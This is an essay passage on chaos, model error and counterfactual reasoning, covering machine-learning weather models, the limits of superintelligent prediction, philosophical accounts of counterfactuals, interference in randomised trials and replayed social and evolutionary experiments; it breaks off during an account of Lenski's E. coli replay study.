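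A simple population model shows how a small error in a model can ruin a forecast. Let x be this year's population as a fraction of some maximum, and let next year's be r·x(1 − x). With r = 3.83, almost every starting population settles into a three-year cycle of about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. With r = 3.82, the population keeps varying irregularly between about 0.16 and 0.96. If the true value is 3.82 and a forecaster uses 3.83, the forecaster's ensemble will eventually put nearly all the probability on three values, while the real population takes many other values. Neither a larger ensemble nor a better count of the starting population would reveal the mistake. Leaving out a small term in an equation can have the same effect.

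A system is structurally stable if every small enough change to its equations preserves the overall pattern of its behaviour. *Climate modelling and structural stability* explains that "hawkmoth effect" is a name, sometimes used loosely, for the damage that model error does when a system lacks this stability.

In their reply, *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg accept that model error seems to ruin some forecasts faster than ordinary chaos does, but ask how common such cases are. In the population model, changing r from 2.90 to 2.91 only moves the final population from 0.655 to 0.656. Structural stability is also a demanding standard. A system can lack it and still have usable long-run probabilities, if a small change to the equations alters the order in which the system visits different regions but hardly alters how often it visits them.

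Frigg and Smith (2022) argue in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, error in its form places limits in principle on its probability forecasts. The population example supports this conditional claim but doesn't show how often real models are structurally unstable. In *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, Bschir and Braunack-Mayer argue that Frigg and colleagues underrate the statistical tools for handling uncertainty about a model's form, but concede that climate models face serious limits. One practical response is to run the ensemble under several plausible sets of equations, because a single model's probabilities are not enough if the answer changes from one set to another.

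### Weather models that miss the growth of small errors

Errors in a model's form can also make a system look more predictable than it is. Several weather models are now neural networks, trained on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a conventional model. They need very little computing power to run. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023), each experiment with the neural network Pangu-Weather took 16 hours on one processor core, compared with 1.3 million core hours for the highest-resolution version of ICON, a conventional model.

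Pangu forecast about as well as ICON but did not reproduce the fast growth of tiny errors. When the runs began with a thousandth of the current uncertainty, the variance of Pangu's winds only tripled in three days and ended up at about 1/100,000 of ICON's. The two models agreed to within a factor of about two when the runs began with the full current uncertainty.

In 2026, Selz and Craig tested six such models and found that none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Pangu and a much larger model, Aurora, showed no fast error growth, which would imply that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. Others showed fast growth, but it came from numerical noise. In two of them, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, it disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the models on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.

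Selz and Craig suspect the training data is the cause, because reanalysis contains errors far larger than the tiny differences they tested. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the problem to missing detail in the data. They simulated a system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, then trained networks of identical design on records that varied in completeness. A network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, forecast them well, but its errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate. A network trained on the complete record reproduced the fast error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

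The same trade-off appears in Pangu, which has four networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With only 24-hour steps, small errors grow slowly and forecasts stay useful for 9.3 days, but with only 1-hour steps, small errors grow fast and forecasts stay useful for just 2.0 days. Part of this loss may come from applying a network 24 times as often, which gives its own errors more chances to build up. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that the 1-hour network produces more variation at the smallest scales than is physically possible, so the fast error growth may not be the real butterfly effect.

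This is a serious defect for counterfactuals about small changes. Suppose someone uses Pangu to test whether a storm would still have formed two weeks later if a patch of air had been very slightly warmer. The runs with and without the warming separate so slowly that the storm forms in both, at the same time and place. An ensemble of runs with tiny differences would agree, which would make the answer look certain. In ICON, the same change could have altered the weather completely by then. These models can have this defect and still forecast well, because real forecasts start with large errors, whose growth the models represent fairly well.

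Selz and Craig note that graphics chips can produce different results even from identical starting states, so rerunning a simulation with nothing changed may not reproduce the original run.

### Skill for an outcome that is already known

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, another neural network. They ran it from a reanalysis state, compared the result with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, gradually fitting longer periods. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the error on day ten by an average of 86%. For 61 of those starting times, they fitted 32 days of weather, and useful skill lasted 27.5 days. They suggested that the atmosphere may be at least this predictable on large scales, and that small-scale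 errors may affect larger scales only weakly.

However, they found each starting state by using the weather it was supposed to predict. Similarly, the number-doubling rule that imitates coin tosses can reproduce any record of real tosses. Writing heads as 1 and tails as 0 gives the binary digits of the starting number, but this doesn't help anyone guess the next toss.

Vonich and Hakim's result means more than that, because they adjusted far fewer numbers than they had to match. In the longest fits, the starting state contained about 1.6% as many numbers as the weather it had to reproduce. So GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere closely for weeks from the right starting state, which is evidence that its equations are good on large scales. But this doesn't show that anyone could have found that state in advance, and Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find it in real time. For periods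 longer than 14 days, they needed adjustments too fine for any weather instrument to measure, and had to switch from 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, to 64-bit.

The adjusted states also helped another model, Pangu, much less, reducing its day-four error by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of this gap may come from differences in the two models' inputs, but the gap also suggests that the adjustments partly compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

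A follow-up by Vonich and Hakim (2026), *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, supports this suspicion. For 36 dates in 2017, they kept the starting state fixed and adjusted the network. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state and 80% for adjusting both. With only 1,536 adjustable numbers, equal to about 0.004% of the network's size, they removed 71% of the error on day ten.

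Vonich and Hakim then allowed a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu's forecast. On their own, the resulting states reduced GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu's by 21%. Without that condition, the reductions were 79% and 14%. They now write that their results cast doubt on their earlier interpretation of the 30-day skill as evidence of a longer limit.

This matters for the abduction step of a counterfactual. A corrected starting state or a corrected model can explain the same ten days of weather almost equally well, but the two explanations can lead to different predictions once something is changed. Agreement between models helps to choose between the explanations, but models trained on the same reanalysis may share its errors.

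### Would a superintelligence do better?

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits any predictor, however capable. They define a superintelligence as something with unlimited cognitive ability, computing power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and they argue that this can make the motion of ordinary objects unpredictable in a surprisingly short time.

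Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. An uncertainty the width of an atom, about 0.1 nanometres, would grow to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is about the size of a disk. So nobody can predict the ball's path for more than about 12 bounces. Even measurements a thousand times finer than an atom, if they were possible, would add only four or five bounces.

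The calculation limits prediction of the exact path, but a player doesn't need the exact path to score well. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, on the forum LessWrong, replied that control usually means avoiding situations one can't predict. Another commenter, on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, wrote that intelligence is about steering events towards intended outcomes, so a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable details. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if the argument from chaos showed that a superintelligence couldn't outdo people, it would equally show that humans can't make successful plans. AI Impacts, the research group that published the posts both commenters were discussing, accepts that one can often predict something else about a chaotic system, such as its statistics.

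These replies refute the idea that chaos makes a superintelligence harmless or weak, but they help much less with a counterfactual about a particular game. Suppose someone asks which disk the ball would have hit on its twentieth bounce had the player released it slightly later. The question is already fixed, and nobody can steer a ball in a game that never took place. With atom-scale measurements, a superintelligence could predict only about 12 bounces, the same as any other predictor with those measurements.

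## Are claims about distant outcomes ever true?

Nobody can compute which disk a pinball would have hit on its twentieth bounce, but a claim can be true even if nobody can check it. The usual test case for claims about distant outcomes is a butterfly that flaps its wings in Brazil a month before a tornado strikes Texas. Is it true that the tornado would not have occurred without the flap?

### The flap and the tornado

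Brett Park argues in *Causation Beyond Manipulation* that the butterfly's flap makes no difference to the tornado's probability, but that without the flap the tornado very probably would not have occurred. These claims seem to contradict each other. Park assumes that the weather is deterministic and chaotic in the ordinary sense, and he sets aside complications such as how reliably small disturbances grow into large ones.

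A butterfly can flap, or not flap, in countless slightly different ways. Park varies only the butterfly and keeps the rest of the atmosphere exactly as it was. Suppose, for illustration, that a tornado strikes a given Texas county on one day in 10,000. After a month of mixing, the ways of flapping that lead to a tornado there on the day in question are scattered among those that don't, and the same is true of the ways of not flapping. Whether the butterfly flaps or not, about 100 of every million ways lead to a tornado, a probability of 0.01%.

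The butterfly happened to flap in one of the rare ways that led to a tornado. If it had not flapped, it would have kept still in one of a million ways, about 999,900 of which lead to no tornado. The chance that the county would have escaped is therefore about 99.99%.

The second claim depends on tornadoes being rare. Park contrasts them with sunshine in the Mojave Desert. A few ways of flapping would have led to cloud there, so the sunshine also depends on the details of the flap, but it very probably would have occurred anyway. After almost any change to the distant past, each later event has about its usual probability of occurring.

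So we also learn very little about the flap from the true claim about it. If the same butterfly had flapped slightly harder, or another butterfly had stayed on its leaf, the tornado very probably would not have occurred either.

### A sneeze just before the tornado

Suppose that John sneezes in London just before the tornado touches down in Texas. The sneeze makes no difference to the probability of the tornado either, but this time because it happens too late and too far away. Every way of sneezing and every way of not sneezing is followed by the tornado.

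| Earlier event and outcome | Probability of the outcome with the event | Probability without it | Would the outcome have occurred without the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flap a month earlier, tornado | 0.01% | 0.01% | Almost certainly not |
| Flap a month earlier, desert sunshine | 95% | 95% | Very probably |
| Sneeze just before, tornado | 100% | 100% | Yes |

The probabilities are invented, and each is conditional on the rest of the atmosphere staying exactly as it was. Park concludes that two events can be independent because the later one is insensitive to the earlier one, as with the sneeze, or because it is so sensitive that the effects follow no pattern. A researcher with records of thousands of flaps, sneezes and tornadoes would find no correlation in either case, so a lack of correlation is not evidence that a particular outcome would have been the same without the earlier event.

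### Does the flap cause the tornado?

Philosophers' accounts of causation conflict on whether the flap causes the tornado. It does not if a cause has to raise the probability of its effect, but it does if the tornado only has to be something that very probably would not have occurred without the flap. By that second standard, countless other small events of the same day also cause the tornado. In 2000, David Lewis proposed that causes are events whose details influence the details of their effects. On that account, nearly every weather event is causally connected with nearly every weather event a month later.

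Park argues that the question has no correct answer. People want to know about causes largely because they want to change things. In everyday life, anything that makes a difference in a single case usually changes the odds as well, so nobody has had to decide which of the two the word "cause" refers to. The flap makes a difference in the single case without changing the odds, so the ordinary meaning of the word does not determine whether the flap is a cause. We could stipulate an answer, but Park doubts that this would change how people think about causes.

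*Does butterfly affect?*, a discussion on LessWrong, contains the same disagreement. The original post argues that a butterfly can't reasonably count as a cause, because its effect disappears among all the other disturbances in the atmosphere. A commenter replies that Pearl's definition of a counterfactual requires removing the butterfly and holding everything else fixed, whereas averaging over the other disturbances answers a question about an intervention. The commenter compares chaos to adding up a long list of numbers and asking whether the total is odd. Switching any one number between odd and even would change the answer, so no number deserves more credit than the rest.

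Park points out that tracing the tornado back to the flap through a chain of smaller steps requires a more detailed description of the atmosphere at each step back, because otherwise the earlier state no longer raises the probability of the tornado. Each short step makes sense by itself. For example, a large temperature difference between the ground and the air above helps explain the tornado, and warm air from the Gulf of Mexico helps explain that difference. But further back, the description eventually becomes too detailed to be about warm air or clouds.

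### When evidence about the actual case stops helping

In the exam example, what abduction revealed about Alice raised her chance of passing without study groups from 31% to certainty. Park's result implies that in a structural causal model of a mixing system, this kind of knowledge becomes less useful over time.

Suppose that evidence about the actual case narrows the starting state down to a small region A, and that the supposed change moves every state in A to a new one, giving a region A′. The probability that the changed run is in some region B at time t is the share of A′ that has reached B by then. Mixing makes this share tend to ν(B), the long-run fraction of time spent in B, wherever A′ lies. To find the effect of an intervention, we apply the same change without any evidence about the case, so we begin with a much larger region. The share of that region in B also tends to ν(B).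 For large t, then,

P(B in the counterfactual run, given the evidence) ≈ P(B | do(change)) ≈ ν(B).

The counterfactual distribution is now the same as the interventional distribution. The rule from the first section, which doubles a number and drops the whole part, shows how this happens. Suppose we know the starting number was between 0.100 and 0.101, and we ask what would have happened if it had been 0.3 higher.

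| Step | Chance of being above one half, as things were | Chance if the start had been 0.3 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 61% |
| 10 | 49% | 51% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |

Without evidence about the starting number, the chance is 50% at every step. The evidence makes the answer to the counterfactual question definite at step 5. By step 10, both the evidence and the supposed change make almost no difference.

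The collapse occurs only if the evidence leaves some uncertainty and that uncertainty includes differences that grow. The second condition can fail when only a butterfly varies, because the possible states then form a thin slice with no volume. The definition of mixing does not cover such slices, and in some mixing systems a slice can shrink instead of spreading. Park argues that such shrinking is unlikely when every variable affects the others. In his simulation of the Lorenz system, a line of starting states spread over the whole attractor.

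The changed run must also have had enough time to separate from the factual one. Until then, the factual run is the best guide to what would have happened. The prediction horizon only roughly indicates when the collapse occurs, since some systems mix slowly even after their exact state has become unpredictable.

A permanent change, such as a brighter sun, gives the system new long-run frequencies, and the counterfactual probabilities converge to those. The counterfactual distribution still converges to the interventional distribution, but that distribution now differs from the one without the change.

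Finally, evidence from after the change must not keep narrowing down the starting state. With the doubling rule it can, because the rule has no noise. If somebody records whether the number is above or below one half at every step up to step 30, each reading gives another binary digit of the starting number, and from those digits one can compute the changed run at step 20 with an error below 0.001. When unknown noise enters at every step, later readings can't narrow down the starting state indefinitely.

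There are therefore three main exceptions to the collapse:

- *Exactly known noise.* If someone has stored the exact starting state and every noise value, as in a computer simulation, they can rerun the system with the change and read off the answer. Given the exact state of a deterministic system, the probability of any later event is 0 or 1.
- *Conserved quantities.* Molecules in a sealed, insulated box mix thoroughly, but their total energy stays the same. If one molecule had started in a slightly different place, nobody could say where it would be an hour later, but the gas would still have almost the same temperature.
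- *Slowly changing variables.* The weather forgets a particular storm long before the season changes. If the butterfly had not flapped in December, the probability of snow on a given day in January would be the usual January figure, which may be far from the average for the year.

In the last two cases, we replace ν(B) with the frequency of B among states that share the conserved or slowly changing quantity. Evidence about that quantity remains useful as long as the counterfactual change would not have affected it.

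### What stays the same in the counterfactual run

Park keeps everything except the butterfly exactly as it was at the moment of the flap. But if the laws of nature are deterministic, an identical past leads to an identical present, in which the butterfly flaps. For it not to have flapped, something besides the butterfly must also have been different.

In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, Hájek sets out the priorities that Lewis published in 1979 for deciding which possible worlds are most like ours. We should first avoid large violations of the laws of nature, then keep as much of history as possible exactly the same, and then avoid small violations. So in the most similar world where the butterfly doesn't flap, history matches ours until just before the flap, a small violation (a "miracle") stops the butterfly, and everything afterwards follows the laws. Pearl's action step is similar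 because it overrides one equation and leaves the others unchanged.

Hájek objects that keeping as much history as possible leads to strange results. Suppose he never clicked his fingers last year. Lewis's priorities imply that if he had clicked them at some time that year, he would have done so at the last possible moment, midnight on New Year's Eve. This preference for late changes matters in a chaotic system because a later change has less time to grow.

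The philosopher Cian Dorr, who argued against such miracles in 2016, keeps the laws intact and lets the past differ slightly. In the Lorenz system, how much the past must differ depends on the direction of the change. Differences in one direction shrink at an exponential rate of about 14.6 as time runs forward, so they grow at that rate when we trace them back. A change of 0.0001 in that direction would require a difference of about 10 only 0.8 time units earlier. A change in the direction in which runs separate shrinks as we trace it back, so it can have a past almost identical to the actual one.

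Barry Loewer proposes holding fixed only the coarse state of the world, such as temperatures and pressures, and letting the exact positions of molecules vary. Park objects with the example of a tornado on a planet too far away for a butterfly's flap to have affected it. The tornado was improbable given the coarse state of that planet's atmosphere, so Loewer's approach wrongly implies that it probably would not have occurred if the butterfly had not flapped.

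The objection is convincing, and it suggests a practical rule. If the change could not yet have affected an outcome, one should keep the actual outcome, however improbable it was. The long-run frequencies apply only to outcomes that the change could have affected. When those outcomes are far enough in the future, all three approaches give them nearly the same probabilities.

### Hájek's argument that most counterfactuals are false

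Park treats a probability of 99.99% as good enough for saying what would have happened. Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, disagrees. He argues that even "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false. Kocurek, in *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, reconstructs the argument in roughly these steps:

1. If I were to jump, there would be some chance of my not coming down. On a common interpretation of quantum mechanics, there is a minute chance that all my particles would end up somewhere else.
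2. If there would be some chance of my not coming down, then I might not come down.
3. "I would come down" and "I might not come down" can't both be true.
4. So it is false that I would come down.

Almost every ordinary counterfactual has some tiny chance of going wrong, so the same argument applies to almost all of them.

Hájek argues that a high chance of an outcome isn't enough to make a "would" claim true. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.999999, and that this is high enough. Then, for each of 100 million tosses, it is true that the coin would land heads on that toss. Together, these claims imply that it would land heads every time. But the chance of that is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so by the same standard the coin would *not* land heads every time. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the contradiction returns with a more heavily biased coin and more tosses.

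The argument also applies if the world is deterministic. "If I were to jump" covers a huge number of exact ways of jumping, and in a very few of them the molecules are arranged so that something extraordinary happens. The supposition doesn't specify which of these ways would occur, so Hájek concludes that the claim is still false.

This version of the argument matters most for chaotic systems. The exact ways of jumping that end badly are so rare that ignoring them seems harmless. Exceptions are much more common for the claim that it would have rained in Texas a month later if the butterfly had not flapped. If it rains there on a third of days, only about a third of the ways of not flapping lead to rain. So even someone who finds Hájek's view of jumping absurd has good reason to reject the claim about rain.

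Lewis tried to protect ordinary counterfactuals by proposing that remarkable coincidences make a possible world less like ours. Hájek objects that what counts as remarkable depends on what people find surprising. Lewis's proposal also would not help with the weather, since neither rain nor dry weather is a remarkable coincidence.

Hájek's argument does not apply when the supposition is exact and the model has no unknown noise. If x in the Lorenz system had been 20.1 instead of 20, with the other variables unchanged, the system would have followed exactly one path. The claim that it would have followed that path is true within the model, even if nobody can compute the path.

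Hájek accepts that most ordinary counterfactuals are still reasonable to assert, and that counterfactuals that state a probability can be true. So he could accept "Without the flap, there very probably would have been no tornado" but reject the same claim without "very probably".

### Are the claims false, unsettled or neither?

Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, tries to defend ordinary counterfactual claims by positing additional facts that could make them true. He considers the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would both have been French? No ordinary fact seems to settle this, but Stefánsson thinks that either they would both have been French or they would not. He proposes that a basic fact about what would have happened makes one of these claims true.

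For the butterfly, this means there is a fact about exactly how it would have kept still, and so about whether the tornado would have occurred. No measurement could reveal that fact, because ordinary facts don't determine it. In his paper on similarity, Hájek complains that these facts have no further explanation and that we would need one such fact for every possible supposition. Even if they exist, they don't help us predict a counterfactual run past the horizon, where we still have to rely on probabilities.

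Kocurek argues that claims about distant outcomes are unsettled rather than false. Someone who says that a coin will land heads may turn out to be right even though it has a chance of landing tails. That chance shows only that nothing has yet settled how the coin will land, and Kocurek thinks the same is true of how a coin would have landed if it had been tossed.

Kocurek also finds a problem with Hájek's premises. Suppose a coin had been going to land heads, but with some chance of not doing so. On that supposition, it would have landed heads. But because of the chance, the second premise implies that it might not have, and the third premise doesn't allow both to be true. The premises therefore seem to make the supposition impossible, even though it describes an ordinary toss. He shows that accepting this result has a worse consequence, which is that a coin couldn't have both some chance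 of landing heads and some chance of landing tails.

Hájek has replied that a claim about a future coin toss is settled when the coin lands, whereas a coin that nobody tosses never lands. Kocurek accepts this difference but doubts that it makes counterfactuals false. He thinks one can be 99.99% confident that there would have been no tornado without the flap, while Hájek considers that claim false, however high the probability of no tornado.

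Dorothy Edgington's solution, as Park explains it, is that a counterfactual with a false supposition is neither true nor false, and that we should accept it to the degree that the outcome is probable given the supposition. Past the horizon, that probability comes from the interventional distribution, and is 99.99% for no tornado and one third for rain. But a probability is normally the probability that something is true, so it is hard to say what this number measures.

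These views differ little for anyone who has to act on such a claim. Stefánsson, Kocurek and Edgington can all use the same 99.99% probability, and Hájek can include it in the claim itself.

Boylan argues in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism* that Hájek's doubts apply to much more than counterfactuals. "If the plate is dropped, it will smash, but there is a chance that it won't" sounds just as wrong as the corresponding sentence with "would". If a small chance makes the "would" claim false, it should make the "will" claim false too.

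Suppose I see a plate slip from your hands but can't tell which hand dropped it. I know it will smash, so I also know that either you didn't drop it with your left hand or it will smash. By a principle Boylan defends, I therefore know that if you dropped it with your left hand, it will smash. But there is a tiny chance that it won't, so by Hájek's reasoning this conditional is false, and nobody can know something false. It follows that I never knew the plate would smash. Boylan thinks we shouldn't give up such knowledge, and should instead reject the principle that chance makes such conditionals false.

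One could resist the argument by treating "will" and "would" differently, and Boylan considers several ways to do so. He also admits that some of the principles linking the two kinds of claim have exceptions. Still, the argument makes it hard to dismiss every counterfactual about a falling plate while trusting ordinary predictions about falling plates.

Boylan's argument doesn't support claims about rain a month after a butterfly flaps its wings. It begins with something we know about the future, and nobody knows a month ahead whether it will rain in Texas on a particular day. So doubting a claim about what the weather would have been is no more extreme than doubting a month-ahead forecast for the same day.

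## What changes when many parts influence one another?

A counterfactual about how a butterfly's flap would affect rain in Texas a month later fails because small differences in the atmosphere grow. In a labour market or an electorate, a counterfactual can fail in a single step, without such growth, just because changing one person's situation also changes what happens to other people.

### Training one person and training everyone

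Suppose a town has 100 people looking for work and 50 vacancies. Employers first hire people who have taken a training course, then fill the remaining vacancies from everyone else, choosing at random within each group. The council picks 20 people by lottery, trains them, and later compares them with the other 80. All 20 trained people have jobs. The others filled the remaining 30 vacancies, so 37.5% of them have jobs. The course seems to raise a person's chance of a job by 62.5 percentage points.

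But if the council trained all 100 people, only 50 would find work, the same number as with no course at all.

| People trained | Trained people with jobs | Untrained people with jobs | Measured effect (points) | Total with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% | – | 50 |
| 20 | 100% | 37.5% | 62.5 | 50 |
| 50 | 100% | 0% | 100 | 50 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 0% | 62.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 50% | – | – | 50 |

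When few people take the course, it helps each of them by moving them ahead of somebody else, which is a case of interference. The example is extreme because the number of jobs never changes. Real training might let employers fill posts that would otherwise stay empty, and then training everyone would do some good. The council still couldn't work out how much from the 62.5 points.

Interference also makes individual counterfactuals ambiguous. Ben was in the untrained group and found no work. We can't say whether he would have had a job if he had taken the course until we specify what happens to the other 99 people. He would have had one if the council had trained him in addition to the original 20, but his chance would have been 50% if it had trained the whole town.

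### When averages survive interference

Researchers often assume that there is no interference because they think their methods require it. Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, ask what an ordinary randomised trial measures when the assumption is false. Their answer is an average they call the expected average treatment effect. Take one way the lottery could have come out, change only one person's treatment, and record how that person's outcome changes. Average this over everyone in the trial, and then over all the ways the lottery could have come out. In symbols, it is the average over all people i of

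E[yᵢ(1; Z₋ᵢ) − yᵢ(0; Z₋ᵢ)]

where yᵢ is the outcome of person i, 1 and 0 mean treated and untreated, and Z₋ᵢ is the random assignment of everyone else.

In the town with 20 trainees, any one of the 80 untrained people would gain 62.5 points by joining the course. If one of the 20 trainees had not taken it, 81 untrained people would have competed for 31 jobs, so that trainee would have lost 61.7 points. The average benefit of the course over all 100 people is 62.3 points, very close to what the council measured.

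How closely a trial matches this average depends on how widely the effects of each person's treatment spread. Two people are linked if someone's treatment affects both of them, and d is the average number of people linked to each person, counting the person themselves. It ranges from 1, when there is no interference, to n, the number of people in the trial, when everyone is linked to everyone. Sävje and colleagues prove that when a separate coin toss decides each person's treatment, the usual comparison of group averages approaches the expected average treatment effect as the trial grows, if d/n shrinks towards zero. The error is at most of the order of √(d/n).

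Suppose a trial covers 10,000 people in 100 separate towns, and one person's training can affect only people in the same town. Then d is 100 and √(d/n) is 0.1, compared with 0.01 if nobody affected anyone else. The error could be ten times as large, as if the trial had only 100 participants. Sävje and colleagues warn that the usual confidence intervals may not reflect this loss of precision. A researcher who ignores interference may therefore get a good estimate but be far too sure of it.

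In a single national labour market, d equals n however many people take part, so the condition fails. The estimate may still be good, but this is not guaranteed. The one-town trial also breaks the condition, but its estimate comes within 0.2 points because each extra trainee changes any other person's chance by less than one point. Suppose instead that each person's outcome equals the total number of people treated, and the researchers always treat exactly 50 out of 100. Treating one more person would add 1 to that person's outcome, so the expected average treatment effect is 1. But everybody in the trial has an outcome of 50, treated or not, so the comparison gives zero.

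Even a perfect estimate of this average describes only the effect of treating one more person under roughly the conditions of the trial. The effect of treating everybody can be different, and Sävje and colleagues cite a proof by Basse and Airoldi that, under similar conditions, no method can reliably estimate it from such a trial, even if the researchers know exactly who affects whom. The council would do better to randomise whole towns, training everyone in half of them and nobody in the rest. In the example, this would correctly give an effect of zero. This design works only if few people look for jobs in other towns.

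### Loops with several solutions or none

In Alice's exam, the hours in the study group affect the score but the score doesn't affect the hours, so we can solve the equations in order. If two variables affect each other, we can't solve either equation first.

Take two shops on a quiet street. Neither attracts enough evening customers alone, so each stays open late only if the other does. Write A = 1 if the first shop stays open and A = 0 if it closes, and use B in the same way for the second shop:

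A = B

B = A

The first shop's lease contains a clause that forces it to stay open, which replaces the first equation with A = 1. The second shop then stays open too. Without the clause, the two original equations would be satisfied if both shops stayed open or if both closed. Even a perfect abduction step can't determine which would have happened, because there is no noise here to infer.

An intervention can also leave the equations with no solution. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, give this example:

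X₁ = X₂ + U₁

X₂ = X₁ + X₃ + U₂

X₃ = −X₁ + U₃

Here X₁ and X₂ increase each other, and X₃ dampens the increase. Substituting the third equation into the second cancels X₁ and leaves X₂ = U₂ + U₃, so there is exactly one solution. If X₃ is instead held at 1, the first two equations become X₁ = X₂ + U₁ and X₂ = X₁ + 1 + U₂. Both can be true only if U₁ + U₂ = −1, which has probability zero when the noise follows a bell curve.

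A real system would still do something after the intervention. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) describes structural causal models as compressed versions of a process in time, which give the states where the process comes to rest. When the equations have no solution, the process doesn't come to rest. In the example by Bongers and colleagues, if the variables update in turn, each trip around the loop adds 1 + U₁ + U₂ to X₁, so X₁ keeps rising or falling until something outside the model stops it.

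Putting time back in can also help to choose between several solutions. Another of their examples has only two variables in the loop:

X₁ = X₂ − X₂² + U²

X₂ = X₁

The two variables must be equal, and their common value can be either U or −U. Let U be 0.5, and suppose each trip around the loop replaces x with x − x² + 0.25. Starting from 0, x goes to 0.25, 0.44 and 0.496, and settles at 0.5. Starting from −0.51, it goes to −0.52 and −0.54 and keeps falling. So −0.5 satisfies the equations, but even a tiny disturbance would drive the system away from it.

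Either of the shops' two solutions can last, so the passage of time doesn't rule one out in this way. If the landlord deletes the clause today, when both shops are already open, they can stay open. If the clause had never existed, both might have closed early from the start. The two suppositions lead to the same equations but can have different answers, so anyone asking what would have happened "without the clause" has to say when it disappears.

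### Letting history run several times

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested how much such accidents of history matter among real people by letting the same small online market develop several times. In its two experiments, often called Music Lab, a total of 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where participants also saw how many earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every world's download counts started at zero.

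In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore. In both experiments, downloads were spread less evenly across songs in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and the ranked column increased the inequality. It was therefore predictable that some songs would become hits.

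It was much harder to predict which songs would become hits. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank from one world to another. The worlds differed from one another more than random halves of the independent group did, so ordinary sampling variation could not fully explain the differences.

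These worlds show the range of outcomes from one starting point, which is an interventional distribution. They can't show what would have happened in the third world if its first listener had skipped a particular song, because every world had different listeners. A researcher could isolate that change in a computer simulation by reusing the same random numbers, but can't do the equivalent with people.

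A follow-up study, *Leading the Herd Astray*, did test a deliberate change. The researchers inverted the songs' popularity, so that the least popular appeared to be the most popular, and let 12,207 participants continue from there. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run.

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019), Macy, Deri and colleagues applied the same design to politics. They recruited 4,581 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, for two experiments. In the first, they divided 2,271 participants among ten worlds and asked them whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers or a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of the worlds, a statement appeared in blue if Democrats had so far been more likely to agree with it and in red if Republicans had. In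 the other two, participants saw nothing about earlier answers.

Without that information, the shares of Democrats and Republicans who agreed with a statement differed by about 0.1 on average. With it, the gap grew to 0.29 among people who identified strongly with their party and 0.21 among the rest. But on 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were more in favour than Republicans in at least one world and less in favour in at least one other. Between any two of the eight worlds, the parties swapped sides on an average of 49% of the issues, about what chance would produce.

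The first few answers mattered a great deal. The gap between the parties among the first ten people to respond to a statement had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who responded later, so it accounts for about 45% of the variation in the later gap. The gap in the worlds without influence accounts for only about 3%. Macy and colleagues suggest that divisions which now look deep-rooted might just as easily have gone the other way. Their evidence supports this mainly for new issues, since they chose statements on which people had few existing opinions. They also found that a statement's own appeal to one party could tilt the result. On a question such as taxes on the rich, that appeal may be strong enough to outweigh the first few answers.

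### Replaying evolution from frozen samples

The biologist Richard Lenski has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving in separate flasks since 1988. The populations began almost identical and live in the same conditions. In all twelve, the bacteria came to grow faster than their ancestor in these conditions, and their cells became larger. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations could feed on the citrate in their growth medium, but by about generation 31,500, one of them could.

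This could have been an extremely rare mutation that might have occurred in any population at any time, or a more ordinary one that was useful only because of earlier changes in that particular population. Lenski's group freezes samples at regular intervals, so Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski could test these explanations in 2008 by thawing bacteria from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. If the mutation was merely rare, the starting point should have made no difference.

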